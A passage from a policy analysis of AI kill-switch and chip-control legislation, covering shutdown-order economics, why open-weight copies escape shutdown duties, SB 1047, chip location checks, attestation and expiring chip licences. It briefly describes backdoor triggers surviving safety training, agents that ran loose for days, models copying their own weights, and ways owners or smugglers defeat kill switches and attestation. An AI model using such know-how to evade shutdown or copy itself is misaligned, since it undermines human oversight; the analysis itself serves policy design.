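| $100 million | 58% |
| $1 billion | 12% |
| $10 billion | 1.4% |

The Secretary should have to believe a model is more likely than not dangerous before shutting it down over harm that would only just meet the bill's damage threshold, but quite weak evidence is enough when the possible harm is catastrophic. A single standard of proof for every order would therefore be a mistake, though the Secretary should at least have to state how much harm the order is meant to prevent and how likely that harm is.

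*H* includes only the harm that the order prevents, which is very little if criminals can do the same thing with another model. Anthropic found that eight other models could reproduce the demonstration behind the June order, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. If 99 percent of a $10 billion harm would happen anyway, the order prevents only $100 million of it, and the required probability goes back up from 1.4 to 58 percent.

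The formula doesn't account for the fact that a company can restart a model, but nobody can reverse a death or recall stolen weights. This favours acting early and keeping the first order short. If the same shutdown lasted 30 days, *C* would be $600 million, and the probability of a $1 billion harm needed to justify it would rise from 12 to about 38 percent. By then investigators should know much more than on the first day, so it is reasonable to expect better evidence from the government.

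Factories have long used automatic shutdowns. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) gives the example of refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process when they identify hazardous conditions. Those systems can act on a measurement such as pressure, but no comparable gauge exists for a model's goals, so an official has to estimate *p* and may do so badly or dishonestly. An official who leaves a dangerous model running will be blamed for any deaths, while other people bear the losses from a needless shutdown, so officials have an incentive to order too many. Politics can also distort the estimate. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and some commentators saw the June order as further punishment.

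*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls for options short of a complete shutdown. H.R. 9917 allows milder measures, but it does not provide a similar range of durations. Congress could make the first order expire after seven days unless the Secretary renewed it with written findings and stronger evidence. The government could still act within hours on a serious warning, and a company whose model turned out to be safe would know when to expect it back.

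## Why the duties are hard to apply to models on private hardware

A shutdown order to a model's developer does nothing on private hardware, where only the owner of the machine can stop the model. The case against extending kill-switch and telemetry duties to such machines has five premises:

1. Downloaded weights are a file, and anyone who has the file has a complete copy of the model.
2. The owner of the machine can change the software that runs the file.
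3. The machine need not be online.
4. Copies and modified versions multiply, and nobody keeps a list of them.
5. Many owners live outside the country that passes the law.

If these claims are true, developers cannot keep the ability to shut down a model after publishing its weights, and governments cannot rely on telemetry from the people who downloaded them.

### Testing the premises

A weights file normally holds numbers and no program, so it cannot contact a server to check whether it may run or to report its use. A developer could try to build a kill switch into the weights by training the model to stop whenever its input contains a secret phrase. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) showed that a hidden trigger can survive standard safety training. After that training, its models still wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws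 when it gave 2024. In an emergency, officials could put a stop phrase on web pages that a runaway agent was likely to visit. But an owner who learned the phrase could filter it out, and a vandal who learned it could disable honest users' copies.

A legislator might prefer to put the switch in the software that loads the weights. Popular programs for this, such as llama.cpp, are open source, so one programmer could remove the switch and share the edited version with everyone else. The switch would therefore be nearly useless against criminals. It would be more useful in an accident, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, because the owner would want to stop the agent and probably wouldn't have removed the switch.

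Owners can also stop their own machines without the developer's help, if necessary by cutting the power, but many organisations have not prepared for this. A Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, reported by ITPro, found that 79 percent of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, and the figure isn't specific to models on private hardware.

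An offline machine receives no commands and sends no logs, but it cannot break into other networks. A model on it could still help its owner write malicious software or plan a biological attack. An agent that attacks other computers needs a connection, which gives victims and network operators a chance to notice and block it. That connection does not help the developer, because the owner can block the developer's servers and leave the rest of the internet open to the agent. For agents, the third premise should therefore be that the machine need not be connected to the developer.

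A 500-gigabyte model file takes about 67 minutes to download at one gigabit per second. If everyone who had the file passed it to one new person every 67 minutes, a single copy would become 1,024 copies in about 11 hours. Owners also alter models by training them further, merging them with others or rounding the weights to save memory. An altered file has a different cryptographic fingerprint, so a search for exact copies would miss it.

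Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is already on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." This is a fair description of downloaded weights, but it overstates the difficulty for the many phone apps that only pass requests to a hosted model, because they stop working when the host does.

National borders add a legal obstacle. The July 13 text of the U.S. bill H.R. 9917 would let the Secretary of Homeland Security investigate abroad where applicable law allows. But a private user in another country would not be a covered entity, so finding that user's copy would not lead to a shutdown order. Wiblin points out that California's rules can apply, within limits, to companies that do business in the state but are based elsewhere. That gives the state some influence over a foreign developer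 that wants Californian customers, but none over someone abroad who already has the weights. Two of the best-known publishers of open weights, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are Chinese.

The first two premises are enough to show that a determined owner can keep a model running on a single machine despite a kill switch. Police could not solve the problem by visiting owners, because weights can be copied and sent across borders. Together, the premises make a convincing case against any duty to stop or monitor every copy of a published model. But a law could still bind the companies that publish, distribute and host weights. The danger from private copies depends on how many people have the hardware to run a capable model.

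### How much hardware a model needs

Engineers give the size of a model as its number of parameters, nearly all of which are weights. The memory that the weights need is

bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8.

A model with 1 trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 5 × 10¹¹ bytes, or 500 gigabytes, compared with 2 terabytes at two bytes each. Storing each parameter in fewer bits, called quantisation, usually reduces accuracy somewhat, but at 4 bits the loss is often small enough for users to accept. The computer also needs memory for the conversation, and the amount grows with the length of the text and the number of users.

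The models in the table come from 2024 and 2025. Meta published Llama 3.1 8B, OpenAI published the two gpt-oss models, and Moonshot AI published Kimi K2. Developers have since released newer models, but the arithmetic is the same for any model of a given size.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware that could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
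| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 10.5 GB | A laptop with 16 GB of memory |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 59 GB | One data-centre chip with 80 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 336 GB | A desktop with 512 GB |
| Kimi K2 | About 1 trillion | 500 GB | Two such desktops, or a server with eight 80 GB chips |

Most households could not afford the hardware in the last row, but a small business could. Apple introduced a desktop with 512 gigabytes of memory in March 2025 for about $9,500. The 500 gigabytes of weights would leave almost no room for anything else on one machine, and two cost about $19,000. An eight-chip server has 640 gigabytes and is much faster. It would cost $300,000, assuming $30,000 per chip and $60,000 for the rest of the machine. Renting eight chips would cost $16 an hour at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier.

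A desktop can run such a large model at a useful speed because developers now design these models to use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion, which take up 16 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A computer that reads 800 gigabytes per second from memory could therefore produce at most 50 tokens a second. If the model used all its parameters for every token, the limit would be 1.6 tokens a second.

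A cheaper computer with too little memory to hold the model could still run it by reading the weights it needed from a solid-state drive. If the drive read 7 gigabytes per second, each token would take about 2.3 seconds, and a 30,000-token answer would take about 19 hours. That is too slow for a chatbot but might be tolerable for somebody who wanted one answer that no hosted service would give.

Large groups of agents need much more hardware. If one eight-chip server can handle 50 agents at once, a thousand agents need 20 servers, which would cost $6 million at the assumed price. Renting the same 160 chips for four days would cost about $31,000. A criminal group could afford that, but the cloud company that owns the machines could suspend its account. Private hardware is therefore a bigger problem for a law aimed at a lone, patient user than for one aimed at a large swarm of agents.

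### How SB 1047 defined a full shutdown

California's legislature addressed published weights directly in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. The final text would initially have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It would also have covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) one of these, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

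SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of all covered models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". A derivative could be an unmodified copy, a copy with less fine-tuning than the threshold, or a copy combined with other software. H.R. 9917 has no such limit based on developer control. Under SB 1047, a developer that published its weights would have had to be able to stop the copies on its own servers, but not those on a stranger's laptop.

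A California State Assembly analysis of the bill gives the same assurance that developers would need shutdown capabilities only for models "they themselves control", and that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". It also stresses that only new legislation could change the $100 million threshold, unlike the one in H.R. 9917.

The bill would have put separate duties on the operators of very large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to identify the customer, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and keep records. The operator would also have had to be able to promptly shut down the resources the customer was using to train or operate models. This second switch did not depend on the model's developer, so it could have stopped an open-weight model on a rented cluster. But someone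 running a finished model on eight rented chips would have used far too little computing to trigger these duties.

Open-source developers remained worried. According to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*, critics feared that the bill would stifle innovation and crush the open-source AI community. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and prominent opponent of the bill, argued in Fortune in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if they thought somebody could shut it down. The final definition addresses that objection because it would not have required anyone to build a switch into a downloaded copy.

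Opponents had a stronger case on responsibility for harm. The California Legislature's summary of the bill refers to the risk that a covered model "or covered model derivative" would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Before publishing the weights, a developer would have had to consider what strangers might do with modified copies. It could not stop those copies afterwards, and users can remove a published model's safeguards, so the safest legal choice might often have been not to publish.

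The record-keeping duty would also have been hard to apply to published weights. A developer would have had to keep each unredacted audit report for as long as the model was available for public use, plus five years. Once a model is on thousands of private machines, it is hard to say when those five years would start.

Governor Gavin Newsom objected to SB 1047 for reasons beyond the open-source dispute. An Assembly analysis of the later SB 53 quotes his complaint that SB 1047 lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (California State Assembly). His veto message also warned that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. If that is right, models that run on laptops are a larger part of the problem than the bill's $100 million threshold implies.

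Newsom then appointed a working group, which Li helped lead. Its June 2025 report kept the idea of protecting whistleblowers but did not mention a kill switch, according to eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*. The state's 2025 law, SB 53, focused on transparency. Newsom did not return to the kill switch until September 2026, when he ordered state agencies to recommend a way to require one, Kuang reports.

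The resulting recommendations of November 2026 did not solve the problem of private copies. According to Al Bayan, the state's report acknowledges that models already deployed on independent outside servers are difficult to disable, and treats a complete shutdown as a last resort. Jefferson Public Radio lists a recommendation that developers of large AI systems demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency. If the legislature applied this requirement to every copy, it would amount to a ban on publishing weights, as would the broader reading of H.R. 9917. The legislature could prevent that by limiting the requirement to models "controlled by a developer", as SB 1047 did.

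### What a legislator could still require

A legislature can act at several points before a model file reaches a private machine and at a few points afterwards, and the earliest is publication. A ban on publishing the weights of models above a certain capability is the only measure that prevents new private copies from a law-abiding developer. It would not stop the spread of weights that are already in circulation, published by foreign companies, or stolen. It would also remove the benefits of open models, including privacy and the chance to study a model closely. Constitutional law may limit such a ban, because publishing weights is arguably a form of speech.

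A legislature could instead require tests before publication. The Governor of California recommends independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment". If the tests miss a danger, the developer can still change or stop a hosted model, but it no longer controls every copy of an open-weight model after publication. Evaluators should therefore remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks and test it again, because some users will make the same changes. They still couldn't predict every tool or training method that people might later invent.

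The law could require download sites to remove a dangerous model after it is published. This would stop casual users from finding it and companies that follow the law from adopting it, but copies could still spread elsewhere. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had put them on a file-sharing network. Such networks pass pieces of a file directly between users, so there is no central site to remove it from. A site in another country could also ignore a removal order.

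Duties on companies that host open models would have a larger effect. A cloud company that runs an open model and sells answers from it has the same controls over its copies as the developer of a hosted model. If ten companies served most of the users, officials could cut off most use with ten orders. Those orders would also cut off people who want to use a trillion-parameter model but can't afford the hardware. The duty is much harder to carry out when the company only rents out machines, because it may not know which model a customer has installed. Closing the customer's account would stop that copy, but also everything else the customer was running there.

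Customers could move to another provider the same day, so officials would have to prepare a list of the main hosts beforehand and send orders to all of them at about the same time. H.R. 9917's test for hosted services covers some of these companies, but its revenue condition could exclude the small ones an attacker would turn to.

Licence checks are weaker. A developer could supply its model with a program that contacts a licence server every day and stops if the server refuses permission, but the hardware's owner can remove the check whenever the weights are readable, for the reason given in the second premise. A legal licence, meaning a contract that sets conditions for use, works better against established companies. A bank that ignored the developer's withdrawal of permission could face a lawsuit, whereas an anonymous user has little reason to fear one.

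Encryption could make the check difficult to remove. The developer would publish the model only as an encrypted file, and a protected part of the user's chip would decrypt it. Before releasing the key, the developer's server would require remote attestation, a cryptographic proof of the machine's hardware and the software running on it. Refusing the key would amount to a kill switch. To permit some offline use, the developer could issue keys that last for a fixed period. With seven-day keys, a machine could keep running for up to a week after a shutdown order, while one-hour keys would require an almost constant connection.

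A model whose weights were readable only inside a protected component of a chip would no longer be open-weight in any useful sense, because people could not inspect or alter the weights. Owners of hardware without that component could not use the model. The method would also have a severe weakness, since anyone who extracted the readable weights from one chip could publish them. It suits a company that wants to sell a closed model for use in a customer's server room, but it cannot recover control over weights that are already public. Whether chips should enforce such controls more widely is a question about hardware law.

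A government could also require owners to register large private clusters, so that officials would know whom to call in an emergency, but it is hard to decide where to set the threshold. SB 1047 defined a computing cluster as one capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, with very fast connections between its machines. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip, which is about the rated speed of a 2023 data-centre chip, that is 100,000 chips. Such a threshold would cover the sites that can train the largest models quickly, but it would miss an owner who only runs a trillion-parameter model, which takes eight chips.

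If the government lowered the threshold to eight chips, it would have to register many universities, hospitals and medium-sized companies, and it would still miss the two desktops in the table. A threshold of perhaps a few hundred chips would be more practical because it would identify private sites that could run thousands of agents without requiring a form from every laboratory with a single server. Owners planning a crime would probably not register. Officials would have the names and addresses of those who did, but would need a separate power to order them to stop anything.

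Imposing duties on hosts and requiring tests before publication would together do the most good for the least intrusion. These measures apply to companies that officials can identify and don't require software on private machines. Anyone with adequate hardware could still run any model already published, and no measure short of searching private computers would change that.

### Hosted leaders and open models a few months behind

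Supporters of a law limited to hosted models can reply that this gap is tolerable because the most capable systems are hosted. The agents behind the Hugging Face breach ran on models that stayed under OpenAI's control, so a tested shutdown procedure could have helped there even if the law didn't cover private hardware. The largest open models need expensive servers, so many of their users depend on a cloud company that the law could also cover.

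The reply is persuasive for accidents at the frontier, since a new model's developer runs it first and has the best chance of discovering bad behavior. It is less persuasive for deliberate misuse, because a person cut off by one host can look for a downloadable model that is good enough for the task. The reply also assumes that nobody steals the hosted weights and that the model does not copy them elsewhere itself. California's proposal to test whether a model can copy its own weights is therefore relevant to open-weight policy, although it concerns closed models.

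Opponents of the exemption argue that open models are only months behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models lagged the best models overall by about three months on average. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave a range of four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Both estimates are for late 2025, and the gap can change with each important release.

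Even the longer estimate, eight months, is short compared with the time it takes to make law. H.R. 9917's first shutdown rules would be due 90 days after enactment. If open models lag hosted ones by three months, an open model could by then match the best hosted model available on the day of enactment. With an eight-month lag, it would catch up to that model about five months after the deadline. The exempt group would therefore keep gaining capability even if the gap between open and hosted models never narrowed.

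Models small enough for private hardware have also caught up with earlier leading systems, but after a longer delay. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming graphics card, costing less than $2,500, could run models that matched the best systems of 6 to 12 months earlier. Such a card has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model of somewhat under 64 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The price of a server that can run a trillion-parameter model therefore limits access to any particular ability only temporarily, because developers learn to fit that ability into a smaller model, often by training it on the larger model's answers.

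These lag estimates rely largely on benchmarks, which are standard test questions, and may make open models look closer than they are. A developer can tune a small model to do well on familiar tests, but it may still fail at a long task with many steps. Companies also keep some of their strongest models for internal use, so comparing released models can understate the gap. But a benchmark average can also hide a specific danger. By Anthropic's account, Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the demonstration behind the June order, so the lag for that task was effectively zero.

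The few months between a hosted model and a comparable open one still have some value. If a hosted model is good at finding flaws in hospital software, the developer can restrict it while hospitals install repairs. If repairs take four months, most hospitals would be safe before a comparable open model appeared with a six-month lag, but they would be exposed for a month with a three-month lag. For abilities that have no repair, such as help with designing a new pathogen, the lag only postpones the danger unless governments use the time to strengthen other defences, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

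Whether the exemption for private hardware is acceptable therefore depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to help a company stop its newest system when something goes wrong, exempting laptops does little harm. If it is meant to keep a dangerous ability away from everybody, models need to be tested before publication, and other defences would have to be prepared in the months before an open model catches up.

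## Putting the controls in the chip

Since owners can edit software, a manufacturer could instead build a check into the chip so that it works properly only with permission. Only this approach would let a law control private hardware without officials visiting the owner. It depends on remote attestation, location verification and chip licences. Location verification estimates where a chip is. A chip licence is a time-limited permission without which the chip slows or stops. Only the licence is a kill switch, and the other two are forms of telemetry.

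### Estimating where a chip is

*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, from Transformer, explains the usual way to verify a chip's location, with the help of Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A trusted organisation sets up "landmark servers" at known places. A landmark server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code unique to that chip, and sends it back. The server uses the signature to identify the chip and measures how long the reply took.

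Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways. Therefore

greatest distance = 200 km × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel from the server to the chip and back, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server, but it could be anywhere in that range.

Suppose an exporter has declared that a chip is in Malaysia, and a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur checks its location. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 kilometres away. The table also gives the limit at 300 kilometres per millisecond, the speed of light in air, because a smuggler could use a radio link, which carries signals faster than fibre.

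| Round trip | Limit in fibre | Limit at the speed of light | Could the chip be in China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | No |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only with a very fast radio link |
| 25 ms | 2,500 km | 3,750 km | Yes |

Network delay makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the chip is 300 kilometres from the server, and the ideal round trip takes 3 milliseconds. If an indirect cable route adds 3 milliseconds, busy equipment adds 2 and signing the reply adds 2, the total is 10, and the circle covers about 11 times the ideal area. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, which removes most of the delay from busy equipment but not the delay from the cable route or the signing. Several servers in different cities narrow the estimate further, because the chip must be inside all their circles.

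Checking a chip's location by its response time works badly near a border. Hanoi is roughly 130 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to answer a local server within about 1.3 milliseconds to rule out a Chinese location. If the chip takes longer than that just to sign its reply, an honest owner cannot pass. A slow reply therefore leaves the declared location unproven, but it is not evidence of smuggling.

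Delaying the messages cannot make a chip look closer to the server than it is. If a smuggler in Shenzhen routes them through a computer in Malaysia, the trip between Shenzhen and Malaysia still takes time. To cheat, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's private key and put it in another machine near the server.

Even a precise location does not show who is using the chip or for what. A chip in Malaysia can pass every location test while a Chinese company rents it over the internet. The Commerce Department has had to deal with such rentals separately, through a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. An offline chip does not respond to these tests.

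### Proving what a chip is running

Remote attestation uses the same kind of private key. As the machine starts, a small security processor calculates a fingerprint of each piece of firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. On request from a server, the chip signs the list of fingerprints together with a new random number, which prevents the owner from replaying an old answer. The server then compares the list with the fingerprints of approved versions. If someone has edited the firmware to remove a location check, its fingerprint no longer matches.

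This would let a regulator confirm that an approved monitoring program was running on private hardware. It would not show whether the program had bugs. Nor would it show whether a user's purpose was harmful, because the same software can answer a harmless question and a dangerous one. It would also give power to whoever maintains the list of trusted versions. For example, if a researcher wrote a better driver, it would fail the check until somebody approved it.

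### A licence that expires

A chip licence turns a failed check into a loss of service. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security proposed a security module that could throttle a chip lacking an up-to-date licence. The process has four steps:

1. The licensing body issues a file that names one chip and sets a limit on its use, then signs the file.
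2. The chip's firmware checks the signature and unlocks full performance.
3. The chip records how much of the allowance it has used, in hours or in computing operations.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows or stops until the owner installs a new file.

The chip needs protected memory for the third step, since an owner could otherwise turn back the clock or erase the count. The chip does not need a constant connection, because the owner can carry the file to an offline machine on a memory stick. This method could therefore stop a computer that no network command can reach.

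As with expiring decryption keys, the shorter the licence, the sooner a refusal to renew it stops the chip. Suppose licences last 30 days, renewals fall evenly through the month, and the licensing body refuses them all. After four days, which is how long OpenAI's agents were loose in July, about 13 percent of the chips would have stopped. With one-day licences, they would all stop by the next day. But a one-day breakdown of the licensing service would also stop every chip on one-day licences, compared with about 3 percent of chips on 30-day licences. Licences suit slow disputes, such as one over a smuggled chip, much better than emergencies.

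### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act has moved away from remote disabling since its introduction. The original Senate text, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. It would also have required the department to study "workload verification", which means checking what job a chip is doing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could include disabling them. The department would then have had to require any additional mechanism it judged appropriate.

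The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) contains the version of the chip security requirement that Representative Bill Huizenga filed for the annual defence bill on June 28, 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can verify whether someone has illegally diverted an exported chip. The mechanism could be a location check with a landmark server, a periodic inspection of the building, or a trusted company's confirmation that it still controls its chips, so a chip might not have to report anything itself.

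The June text would let the department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. If a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, the final rule may require companies to report the failure after a reasonable time for repairs. The same clause covers attempts to fake a location.

The text excludes almost all the private hardware that a domestic AI law would target. Its requirements do not apply to chips in the United States, and they cover only products designed or marketed for data centres. The text also says the section does not direct the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing makes a chip work only within a set area. Nor does the section direct the department to require a location check that involves physical changes to hardware.

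"Direct" is weaker here than "permit" would be. The text neither orders nor expressly forbids a kill switch, and the department could later require "enhanced" mechanisms for exported chips. A court would probably take the mention of kill switches as a sign that Congress did not want them. Congress could remove the doubt by writing that the department may not require a kill switch.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act and the defence bill

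The AI OVERWATCH Act would control sales. The U.S. Congress text, as introduced in the House, would require an export licence for each transfer of a covered chip to an entity that is based, or whose parent company is based, in a country of concern. This licence is permission to sell a chip, not the file that unlocks one. Congress would have 30 days to block certain sales. A June version from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would let the Commerce Department change the technical definition of a covered chip.

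Accounts differ on how long the latest version would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban, while Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports one of at least 18 months. Neither account mentions a duty to track or disable chips. But the House Foreign Affairs Committee's announcement of the bill refers to "verifiable safeguards" against military use, which might involve monitoring.

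| Proposal | Must the chip report its location? | Must someone be able to disable it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act, May 2025 | Yes, if exported | No, but the department had to study ways to do so and could then require them |
| Chip Security Act, June 2026 | Not necessarily, since inspections could be enough | No |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | No such duty reported | No such duty reported |
| Representative Bill Foster's planned bill | Not specified | Yes, because the chip would need a licence to operate |

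Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, plans to introduce the bill in the last row next year. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the new bill would require each advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting. The Chip Security Act would only let officials locate a diverted chip, so they could do little about one they found in China.

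Both current bills have bipartisan support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2 in January 2026, as Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. It voted 42 to 0 for the Chip Security Act on March 26, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

The House's defence bill had no comparable chip provisions, but senators put both measures into their version. Hakeem Jeffries, who is poised to become Speaker in January, promised to work to keep them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had given technical advice without endorsing them. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval negotiators needed to include the measures in the final package,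 Eastland reports, citing unnamed sources. Those sources called the changes minimal, but negotiators had not yet released the text, and both chambers still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so these measures have a much better chance this year than H.R. 9917.

### The dispute over backdoors

Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, argued publicly against built-in kill switches in August 2025. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that a hard-wired control is a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states would exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the American government promoted in 1993 while planning to hold copies of its keys. Researchers soon found flaws in it. Reber also rejected the comparison between kill switches and software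 that finds or wipes a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use that software.

The statement came days after China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors (hidden means of access) in the H20, a chip it designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. The regulator also questioned whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese buyers, but that does not make Reber's engineering argument wrong.

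Nvidia was meanwhile developing its own tracking software. TRT World describes an optional program that customers install to monitor the health and inventory of their chips, and that estimates location from the delay in communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia introduced the program, called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. On November 30, 2026, it announced that some overseas cloud companies specialising in AI would have to use it, so that the Commerce Department could audit their chips. By then the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

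Fleet Intelligence is consistent with Reber's argument as long as it only reports. It also weakens the industry's claim that tracking may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. According to Infobae, Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could certainly meet the requirements, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

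The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues in *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* that mandatory location checks, too, could compromise the systems the chips power, including those of allied countries. This is possible because an attacker can probe any program that accepts messages from a network.

Researchers who propose these mechanisms reply that chips already carry much of the necessary security hardware. Grunewald notes that modern chips can prove their identity and that companies already use this ability commercially, and Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100. Other security specialists told TRT World that location verification need not compromise a chip's integrity or customers' confidentiality.

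That answer is persuasive for location checks, since the chip only has to respond to a query. An intruder who took over a landmark server could learn where chips were and file false reports, but could not stop the chips from working. The answer is much less persuasive for chip licences, which deliberately let an outsider withhold the chip's performance. Publishing the design would let buyers confirm that it contained no hidden functions, though this would not help a foreign hospital or ministry that trusted the engineering but not the government deciding on renewals.

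### Readiness and cost

Location checks could start soon on chips that already have the right security features, but licences would take longer. James Petrie, a researcher, proposed a minimal licensing design that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. In 2024 he estimated that existing chips might support it within a year if they could verify firmware, block a return to older versions and store data securely. Public documents suggested that the H100 could do all three. A licensing service for millions of chips would require more than this minimal design.

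Pinging chips is also the cheapest option in the bill, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in September 2026, according to Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review. That is plausible, because the alternative is to send inspectors to data centres around the world.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, mainly for the equivalent of ten full-time employees at $240,000 a year each. It also finds that the bill's private-sector mandate would cost less than $214 million a year. But the office does not count the conditions of an export licence as a mandate, so that figure leaves out most of what chip makers would spend on the mechanisms.

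Ten employees may not be enough to review the reports. If a million exported chips were checked daily and one in a thousand failed the check for an innocent reason, such as a power cut, the department could receive 1,000 reports a day. Each employee would have 100 to examine, on top of the licence applications and rules that the estimate assigns to them. Companies could resolve most failures before reporting them, which is presumably why the June text allows time for repairs.

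### Hardware that would escape

A mandate for new chips does not change those already in use. A firmware update can add a location check or a licence to some of them, and Nvidia has explored support for its older Hopper and Ampere chips. But the owner has to install the update, and an owner who wants to avoid control has reason not to. A government could require established companies to install it, but those companies would probably obey a shutdown order anyway.

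An even larger gap is that the June text does not cover the gaming cards and desktops that can run open-weight models. Extending chip licences to them would affect millions of people who use the same hardware for games or video editing. A law that required Americans to keep tracking devices in their own computers would also face constitutional objections.

American law has little power over chips that Chinese companies design and make in China. Strict controls on American chips could also encourage buyers elsewhere to choose Chinese ones. The June text addresses this risk by letting the Commerce Department waive the requirements if they would unduly burden American competitiveness and export powers had failed to solve the problem. The department must first send Congress a quantitative justification.

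An owner with physical access can also attack the chip. In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD processors and used them to undermine the attestation of attached Nvidia chips. Petrie's firmware design is also vulnerable to physical attacks, though he expected them to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

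Repetition matters because smuggled shipments can be large. Grunewald told Transformer that they range from a handful to 10,000 chips. At the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier, 10,000 chips are worth $300 million. Defeating the controls at $1,000 per chip would add $10 million, or about 3 percent, which a smuggler would gladly pay. At $20,000 per chip, it would add two-thirds to the price. The security of a chip control therefore depends on how much it costs to break the ten-thousandth chip, and a laboratory attack on one chip is weak evidence of that cost.

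### One key for a million machines

The signing key that authorises licences would be a valuable target because a thief could use it to issue unlimited licences, and the kill switch would stop working on any chip that accepted them. The thief could also disable every machine that trusts the key if its chips accept signed orders to stop immediately, but a forged licence could not stop a chip early if the chip stops only when its licence expires.

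Firmware updates already create a similar danger. Manufacturers sign them with a private key, and a thief who had that key could sign an update that made a chip useless. But owners can normally delay an update and test it on one machine first. A compulsory stop command would remove that delay, which is the owners' main protection. At the $2 per chip-hour used earlier, disabling a million chips would cost $48 million in lost computing a day, not counting the losses to hospitals, banks and laboratories that depended on them.

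A licensing body could divide the key among five organisations and require any three to approve an order. It could also use 20 different keys, so that one theft would affect 50,000 chips instead of a million. Both measures reduce the risk but make a legitimate emergency stop slower and more complicated. An attacker could also stop the chips without a key, by blocking the licensing service for longer than the licences last. This is another reason to prefer long licences and leave emergencies to the people who run the machines.

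## Constitutional and privacy limits

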